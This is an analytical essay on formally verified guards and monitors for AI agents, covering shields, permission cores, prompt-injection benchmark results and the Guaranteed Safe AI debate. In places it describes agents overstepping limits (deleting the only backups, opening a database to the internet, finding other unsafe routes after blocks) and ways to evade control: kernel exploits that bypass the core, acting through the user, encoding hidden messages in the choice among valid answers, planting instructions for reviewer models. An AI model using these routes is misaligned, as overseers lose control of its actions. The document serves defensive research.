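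*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel. Language models translate the manual into formal rules about the order of tool calls and the values of their arguments. Software then computes the shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment, as it would for a water tank. If a payment manual required a check of the supplier register before any transfer, the shield would block a transfer made before that check.

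### What the proofs cover

| System | What is proved | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agenra | Each call that the core admits is within its quotas and the permissions of both user and application, and a looked-up account comes from the designated lookup | The Python code that translates policies and passes on calls, the labels on data sources, the lookup service and the tools |
| L3M | The harness creates no token without a grant, and a new subagent's permissions never exceed its parent's | Lean's kernel and compiler, Linux, Git, some C code and the human's choice of permissions |
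| Tether | The test policy has seven safety properties, for abstract action sequences of any length | The operating system, the network proxy and the translation into abstract actions |
| MENTOR | Solving the game identifies the calls that break the formal rules or make a breach unavoidable | The translation of the manual and the model that labels free text |

The proofs for the first three systems are in Lean, while MENTOR uses standard results about games. None of the four has a noninterference theorem. Sistla and colleagues explain that noninterference compares several possible runs, so a monitor that observes only one cannot enforce it exactly.

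The proofs for L3M cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that these checks combine into a safe harness, but they have not proved a theorem about a whole session. The proofs for Tether cover only what happens after it has identified the abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues tested the identification step with randomly generated sequences of file operations, which cannot rule out errors.

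MENTOR's trusted core includes a learned component, a second language model that reads the task and any free-text results during a run and turns them into the facts that the formal rules use. If this labeling model wrongly recorded that a supplier was in the register, the shield would correctly apply the rules to a false fact. The guarantee therefore holds for any agent, but it depends on the labeling model recording the facts correctly.

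### After a refusal

The simplest response to a forbidden call is to stop, as in the LLMbda calculus, where a failed label check ends the run with an error. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in the language, therefore lets the model test and repair its plan in an artificial world before running it in the real one. When Tether refuses a command, it discards the file changes and drops the network request, so the agent can try something else from the same state. Agenra can deny a call or pause it until some requirement is met, and neither uses up quota.

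In L3M, the model never sees a tool for which it has no token. The harness runs a call without review if it can undo the effects or if a token has limited them in advance. It sends any other call to a second model for review. The agent can then keep the call, replace it or withdraw it. If the two models still disagree, a human decides, and when no human is present, the default is to reject the call. Under these rules, a payment to an account listed in the tool's token would run without review even though nobody can undo it, and the only human approval would have come from the person who wrote the list.

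MENTOR returns the rule the call would have broken and suggests a permitted next step, such as checking the register first. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished while a required step is missing, up to a limit on the number of calls. For models that expose the probability of each next word, it can set the probability of unsafe calls to zero and raise the probability of useful ones.

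Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five runs. On one set of business tasks, the share for the model Gemma 4 was 51% without a shield, 47% with Progent and 72% with MENTOR. They found that agents behind the other systems often kept repeating a blocked call. Ordinary shields can keep a system safe while the agent makes no progress. MENTOR's advice reduces that problem but does not guarantee completion, because the agent may ignore it.

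### Security and lost usefulness

Garby and colleagues tested Randori and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each task, and ran every combination three times. The table gives their results with MiMo-v2.5. The last column excludes the CaMeL runs under attack that did not finish.

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
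|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, label checks off | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, label checks on | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, endorsement off | 54.2% | 56.2% | 0 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's checks stopped the last few attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks it completed. Randori kept most of its usefulness because it could endorse untrusted data. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error in the first column are more than 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

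Most of the protection came from separating the plan from the data. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call that the agent would never have planned for the user's task, so only the other 47 tested whether labels added protection.

Randori failed in two of its 1,296 runs under attack across three models. Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2 on the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Turning off endorsement blocks this attack, but it also makes the legitimate task impossible. No label can distinguish the original contents from the attacker's, because in both cases the user has asked the agent to follow an untrusted file.

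Tether's tests used recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in which it could observe and interpret every action, and it wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those, the agent had edited a protected file that the task did not mention. In 17 others, the agent had read a sensitive file, often through a search of the whole disk. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

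These results may overstate how well Tether works. Sistla and colleagues refined its policy on benchmark runs, so it may make more mistakes on unfamiliar work. The recorded agents also could not respond to a refusal, so the tests do not show how many tasks they would have finished another way.

Eisenach and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness by running live agents on 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. L3M solved 41.7% within three attempts when the agent had an unreviewed shell. Without the shell, when every tool was either reversible or limited in advance, it solved 27.0%. Claude Code solved 59.5% with the same model and no permission checks, but part of its lead over L3M is due to L3M's untuned harness. Having a second model review shell calls did not measurably change the success rate but roughly doubled the number of model calls in successful attempts.

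### Results depend on what the trace records

Some permission rules refer to earlier events, such as an approval, so researchers can test them only on recorded runs that include those events. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to existing recordings. Each rule required an approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, sending it outside the organization or moving money. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs.

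The false alarms were largely due to the AgentDojo recordings, in which the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later. A rule against unapproved payments therefore flags every payment, which is no better than searching for the tool's name. On the banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks, but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

The recordings do include the recipient of each payment, so Kekatos and colleagues could test a narrower rule that flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in earlier account records. This rule raised false alarms in 24.0% of harmless banking runs, down from 44.0% with the general rule on payments, but it also detected fewer successful attacks (70.0%, down from 79.2%). They could not test rules with deadlines, such as approval within the past 24 hours, because AgentDojo does not record times.

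Other recordings contain more of this history. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, users gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. A high false-alarm rate on AgentDojo may therefore be a poor guide to a rule's performance in a system that records approvals. But τ-bench includes no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a rule would detect. Kekatos and colleagues propose that every recording include 12 fields, among them the time, the source of the data and the identity of any approval. They replayed fixed recordings, so their figures measure how often a rule would fire, not how many tasks it would prevent.

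### Limited effects without a limit on poor work

Robustness limits how much worse the result of a whole task can be than the best possible result, while a permission check limits which effects the agent can have. If the core allows one payment of at most $500 to any of three suppliers, even an adversarial model can pay at most $500, and only to one of those suppliers. Like a shield's guarantee, this limit does not grow with the size of the task.

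The same check does not limit how badly the agent does the permitted work. The model could pay the wrong one of the three suppliers, or pay nobody and leave the user with a late fee. Eisenach and colleagues state that none of L3M's theorems show that a patch is correct. Sistla and colleagues say that no monitor of this kind can stop an agent from putting harmful code into a file it has permission to edit. They estimate that 28.2% of runs on one of their benchmarks and 22.1% on the other could be judged only by examining content.

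In Shivakumar and colleagues' experiments, an unguarded Qwen model sent out the confidential report in 15 of 20 runs under attack. With Agenra it never did, and a simpler handwritten guard worked equally well. But the guards did not help Qwen with its real task of delivering the report. It completed that task in only five of the 20 runs, with or without a guard, although it had completed all five of its runs without an attack. In separate trials with newer Claude models, none of the attacks on GitHub tasks succeeded even without a guard, so those trials could not show any security benefit.

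To bound the quality of the work as well, the core would need a fallback that could finish the task, as CGPA's solver can. For the payment, this might be a person who pays the invoice by hand.

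## Whether the template transfers to AI agents, premise by premise

An agent behind a permission check can pay only the accounts on its list, and a model that plans battery use behind CGPA can raise the bill only by a limited amount. The claim that the same design can bound the harm from AI agents in general rests on six premises:

1. The specification, or the cost that the core limits, captures the harm that matters.
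2. Every effect of the agent passes through the trusted core.
3. A safe fallback exists in every state the system can reach.
4. The trusted core and its model of the world are correct.
5. The guarantee holds for every output of the learned component, including outputs that an adversary chooses strategically.
6. The loss that the guarantee still permits is small enough to accept.

If all six premises are true, the agent can do no more harm than the people responsible for it have agreed to accept, whatever the model inside it does. Anyone who doubts this conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

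The premises are easy to accept for GUARD's cache. The only harm is a miss, and the core carries out every eviction and can always evict a random old page instead. The core's model of the world is just a list of requests. The bound holds for arbitrary predictions as long as nobody adapts the requests to the core's random choices, and the operator can decide whether the permitted number of misses is tolerable. Each premise is harder to defend for an agent that writes code, buys goods or advises people.

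### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for applying this design to advanced AI. The proposal has three components and allows the AI itself to remain a black box. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the AI meets the specification, or to bound the probability that it doesn't.

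They argue that testing cannot replace such a guarantee, because testers may miss a serious failure. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

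*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) answers that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or society. For example, the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander proved that its onboard software was free of certain design errors, but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified software, but denies that they are a substitute for work on AI safety.

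Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) defends a narrower claim. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, considers the approach suitable for power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, but not for chatbots. In a comment, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to show that it is important. The objection does not count against proving that a power grid stays stable, but it has force because such a proof does not limit what a general-purpose assistant tells its users.

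Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded research on the proposal since mid-2024. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency would stop paying for specialized AI systems to do this work, because it expected that ordinary frontier models would soon have the necessary skills. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's program thesis of May 2026, reports that £18 million went instead to general tools for modeling and verification. The program's first applications are in cybersecurity, where the system to be verified is itself made of symbols.

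### Harm that the specification leaves out

Suppose a hospital's purchasing committee asks an agent for a report on a new drug. A trusted core can check that every study the report cites exists and that every quotation matches its source. If the agent leaves out the one trial that found liver damage, the report still passes every check, and the agent does harm through its advice when the committee buys the drug.

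Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the world, so a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult with a black box. Similarly, *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation from its proof because its rules refer to actions, not to the meaning of text.

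An agent can also do harm while obeying its rules. A purchasing agent limited to $500 per order can still place ten orders in a day. If its designers add a cap of $500 a month, it can sign a two-year contract at $400 a month, committing its owner to $9,600. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A simple measure of harm may match people's judgment in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system searches for outputs that score well on it. A worst-case guarantee has to assume that the agent will find the most harmful output the rules allow.

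Writing the rules is difficult even when people know what they want. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a benchmark in which language models translated requirements from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The survey rates the evidence for most of its main findings as very uncertain, and newer models may do better. Still, a translation error would put a wrong rule inside the trusted core.

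The best reply is to specify what is known to be safe, without trying to describe every harm. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, gives the example, in a comment on Ammann's reply, of a DNA synthesis machine that would make only sequences a biosafety board had approved. The proof would then not have to predict which new sequences are dangerous. Designers can also specify the behavior of a whole system when they cannot specify its parts. For example, a rule for a self-driving car can require a minimum distance from obstacles without defining what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly.

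Moon and Varshney add that many of the most serious harms require an identifiable action. To steal a model's weights, make an irreversible payment or tamper with a monitoring system, an agent has to send, pay or change something, and a rule can forbid that action. The reply is convincing for such harms, but it does not help the hospital committee, because an agent restricted to a list of approved sentences could not write a useful report on a new drug.

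### Effects that bypass the core

Moon and Varshney proved guarantees for a core that does control every effect. The core is PocketFlow, a small program for running agents. The proof allows the model to return any action of four types. Whatever the model returns, PocketFlow reads files only inside the agent's workspace, calls only approved tools and takes no more than a set number of steps.

The theorem assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the four types of action. Moon and Varshney list several ways this could be false, including direct network access, errors in the Python software that runs the program, and faults in the operating system or hardware. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw that remained in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let attackers gain unauthorized privileges. An agent that exploited such a flaw could act without using any of the four.

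They argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models improve, because it depends only on ordinary code. This is true of the theorem, but the theorem assumes that the layers beneath the core have no exploitable flaws. That assumption may become less safe as agents become more capable, because they get better at finding such flaws.

A core can also mediate every effect and still control very little. If one of the approved tools is a general-purpose shell, the proof shows only that the agent used the shell, not that its commands were harmless. The remedy is to allow a narrower set of actions and add a sandbox underneath to contain whatever gets past the core. However, L3M solved fewer of its test tasks without a shell.

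Designers can also verify more of the layers underneath. In a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI-written code to make verification affordable for much more infrastructure. It argues that verification can secure substantial portions of the vulnerable components, although it cannot remove all risks.

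Verified software cannot close one remaining route, in which the agent acts through its user. For example, an agent without network access can ask its user to run a command on another machine. The core handles only a message, and the user carries out the action.

### When doing nothing is harmful

A core that blocks an action needs something safe to do instead. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so they call for a trusted backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For an agent that handles office work, the usual fallback is to refuse the action and stop.

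Suppose an agent orders insulin for a hospital. If an adversary replaced the agent and ordered nothing, no spending rule would stop it, and the hospital would run out of insulin.

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that duties are harder to check than prohibitions. If a program must never open a safe, an observer can confirm a violation by watching it happen. A duty to answer every customer eventually is a liveness property, like the rover's, so no finite record can prove a violation. None can prove compliance either, because the next customer may never get an answer.

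As with shields, a deadline solves this problem. The core could place a standing order for insulin if the agent has not ordered enough by the time stocks run low. If delivery takes three days, the core has to act while at least three days' supply remains, or six days' supply at the normal rate if an emergency could double consumption. The agent can then save money or reduce waste by predicting demand, but it cannot leave the hospital without insulin, provided the supplier delivers on time and consumption never more than doubles.

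This reply works when someone can write a crude but adequate substitute for the agent. For open-ended work, the substitute is usually a person. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) warns that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve requests carelessly.

Refusals can also leave the work undone without making the agent safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is only one study, but its result is consistent with tests of MENTOR, in which agents kept repeating blocked calls until a shield suggested an alternative.

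Ammann's 2026 thesis suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. That standard is demanding for a system that might damage a healthy ecosystem. In the hospital, it could permit an agent that is no better than having no orders at all, so the standing order is the better benchmark.

### Errors in the model of the world

Every shield depends on a model of what can happen next, and Dickson doubts that anyone can build such a model for the threats that matter most. He argues that proving a virus with a given genome is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation of one unusually simple cell covered only 20 minutes.

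Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For the virus, it would be enough to check every pair of one viral protein and one protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus enter. This test would not require simulating a body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

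The reply reduces the problem but does not solve it, because a sound test still needs a reliable upper limit on how strongly two proteins can interact. Ammann agrees that the full scheme is too hard for current methods, and Hatfield-Dodds likens the biology required to a thousand years of progress. The machine with an approved list avoids the problem because the board makes the biological judgment, so the proof doesn't have to include it.

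Human behavior is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could include a set of possible reactions, with safety required for each. This may work for a driver in the next lane, because a car has a limited range of movements. But someone who reads a report could react by doing nearly anything a person can do, so requiring safety for every possible reaction would rule out every report.

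Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This argument may show that the AI can have such a model, but not that people can extract it, inspect it and prove theorems about it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research goal and describes them as still challenging to construct.

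Small errors in a model add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about *n* steps gives a probability of safety of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

A battery that makes a decision every hour takes 8,760 steps in a year. If ε is one in 10,000, the formula guarantees safety for the whole year with a probability of only 42%. To reach 99%, ε has to be below about one in 870,000. An adversary could also steer the system toward situations where the model is least accurate, so an error rate measured in ordinary use may underestimate the rate under attack.

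For this reason, the proposal includes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds remarks that such monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but the theorems hold only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. The monitor helps only if it detects the disagreement while the backup can still prevent the harm.

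Errors can also enter through the specification that the core uses. Moon and Varshney had language models write specifications and proofs for two agents built on PocketFlow. For one agent, a model that could read the agent's code never filled in the record that a safety condition referred to, so the condition was true only because it had nothing to apply to. The specification passed all three quality checks and the proof was valid, but nothing restricted the effect the condition was supposed to cover. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that every safety condition applies to something that can occur.

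Even a correct proof may not apply to the device actually in use. Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesizer sold with a proof could know that the device they received matches the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists nearly the same question among the program's open problems.

### Outputs chosen to defeat the check

A coding agent's output is often a program, and a core may have to decide whether the program is safe before it runs. Pérez-Acle proves that no checkable set of rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. He describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a locked safe only if it finds one. The program does nothing wrong in tests of up to a million steps, but it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so proving it safe would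 mean proving the conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics.

Any set of rules that fits in *n* bits and approves no unsafe programs will fail to approve some safe program of about *n* bits. A longer set that also approves no unsafe programs may approve that one, but it will fail to approve another safe program. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attributes a similar limit to the amount of information in individual cases, so faster computers would not remove it.

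These theorems do not refute the premise, because a core only has to reject unsafe programs, not judge every program correctly. Pérez-Acle himself proposes that a gatekeeper use a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It can admit or refuse programs in neither group. A core that admits only programs with a valid proof of safety would reject the Goldbach program and lose very little. Few of the 2.2 million random programs in his simulations caused the difficulty, which comes mainly from programs designed to cause it.

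If programs have a time limit, the core can in principle check any rule by running the program for that long. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is never wrong must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. To enforce a prohibition, the core may therefore do just as well by running the program under supervision and blocking the forbidden action if the program attempts it.

An agent could also pass every check while using its choice of answer to send a message. If 1,024 different delivery plans satisfy a specification, the agent can convey ten bits with each plan it chooses, so 100 plans can carry 125 characters to an accomplice who knows the code. In a reply, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The agent can then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. This could work for a calculation with a single right answer, but not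 for a report, which can be written in many acceptable ways.

Checks that rely on another language model do not satisfy the premise at all. He and Yu describe an agent that has to fix a database connection and does so by opening the database to the whole internet. Another has to free disk space and deletes a folder called "active", which holds the only usable backups. Both commands are valid, and both agents have permission to run them.

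He and Yu's system has a panel of different language models vote on each change. In tests on simulated cloud changes, excluding ambiguous cases, a single reviewing model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. This large improvement would carry over to future changes that resemble the ones tested, but an adversary could choose changes that don't. It could also plant instructions in the material that the reviewers read, an attack that He and Yu include in their threat model.

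A fixed rule against public access to databases would stop the first agent every time. But someone has to think of the rule in advance, and a rule that protects every folder of backups would also block legitimate cleanup. The panel covers more kinds of mistakes than fixed rules do, but its guarantee for each is weaker.

### How much loss is acceptable

A proved limit may still be too high. Suppose 10,000 households use purchasing agents with the same underlying model, each with a spending cap of $500 a month. If an attacker compromises the model, all the agents can fail at once, and the caps allow a total loss of $5 million a month. An engineer who expected independent failures would have planned for a few bad purchases a month.

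The provider could also cap the total its customers pay any new seller in a day. With a $20,000 cap, a fraudulent seller could take no more than that before someone had a chance to investigate, though an attacker with many seller accounts could take more. The core can enforce this cap only if it handles all the agents' payments, so limiting harm to society may require a larger core than limiting harm to one user.

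Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a specification state how often society will tolerate accidents of each size, and that people set these figures through collective deliberation. Regulators of other dangerous industries already use such criteria. For some harms, no multiple of a benchmark is acceptable, and an absolute prohibition is needed. A competitive ratio of 3 may be reasonable for an electricity bill, but if even the best available policy allowed one pathogen release, nobody would accept a policy that allowed three.

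The limit also has to leave the agent useful enough for people to adopt it. Hatfield-Dodds argues that restricted systems would lose out to generally capable ones. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the work of verification to go into the first specifications and tools, which would make each later system much easier to verify. Language models have since made proofs far easier to produce, but in a 2026 thesis, Ammann considers timely international agreement on verifying gatekeepers less likely than the program had assumed in 2024. The program now aims to make society more resilient instead.

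### Five tasks

The table applies the premises to five tasks. It assumes that designers build the core as carefully as current methods allow.

| Task | Does the specification capture the harm? | Does every effect pass through the core? | Is there a safe fallback? | Are the core and its model correct? | Does the guarantee cover any output? | What loss remains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery dispatch | Yes, as limits on power and cost | Yes, if only the core controls the battery | The solver, if it always has a safe action | Only if the model allows for forecast errors | Yes for power; for cost, only with reliable estimates | A higher bill |
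| Code change with a formal specification | Only the properties it states | Yes, if the agent can only submit code | Keep the old code, unless it is dangerous | Depends on the proof checker and the model of the machine | Yes | Flaws outside the specification |
| Cloud configuration | Known dangers only | Yes, if all changes use one gate | Restore the old state, if backups survive | Hard to ensure, because services depend on each other | Yes for fixed rules, no for learned reviewers | Anything from a short outage to lost data |
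| Online purchasing | Spending and sellers, but not quality or need | Yes, if the agent has no other way to pay or sign | Buy nothing, or use a standing order | Depends on correct prices and seller identities | Yes for the spending cap | The whole budget |
| Research report for a human reader | Citations and format, but not misleading content | The text does, but readers' decisions do not | Withhold the report or have a person write it | No adequate model of readers exists | Only for checks of form | No limit from the core |

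Battery dispatch comes closest to satisfying all six premises, and Ammann proposes energy systems as one application in a 2026 thesis. The remaining work is mostly measurement, such as finding how far demand can differ from the forecast.

A code change does nearly as well if the specification is right. ARIA notes that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. The fallback may be the weak point, because if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the old code, a core that rejects every repair leaves the system exposed.

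For cloud configuration, the core can copy the backups to storage that the agent cannot reach, and only then allow deletions. Data deleted by mistake can then be restored, though this takes time. The premise about fallbacks therefore holds by design, even for mistakes that nobody thought to forbid. Backups cannot undo a leak of confidential data through an open database, so the rule against public access is still necessary.

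When an AI agent buys something online, the premises can hold for money but fail for everything else. The buyer knows the most money she can lose, but the core has no information about whether she needed the goods.

The research report does not satisfy the first premise, and the core around the agent cannot fix that. But the hospital committee can set a limit elsewhere. It could decide in advance that at most 20 patients will receive a new drug until doctors have checked those patients' livers for six months, whatever a report recommends. The committee's rule is the trusted core, and the report is a prediction. The rule does not protect those 20 patients, but it keeps a misleading report from harming hundreds more. It works only if the committee follows it even when a later, equally persuasive report recommends an exception.
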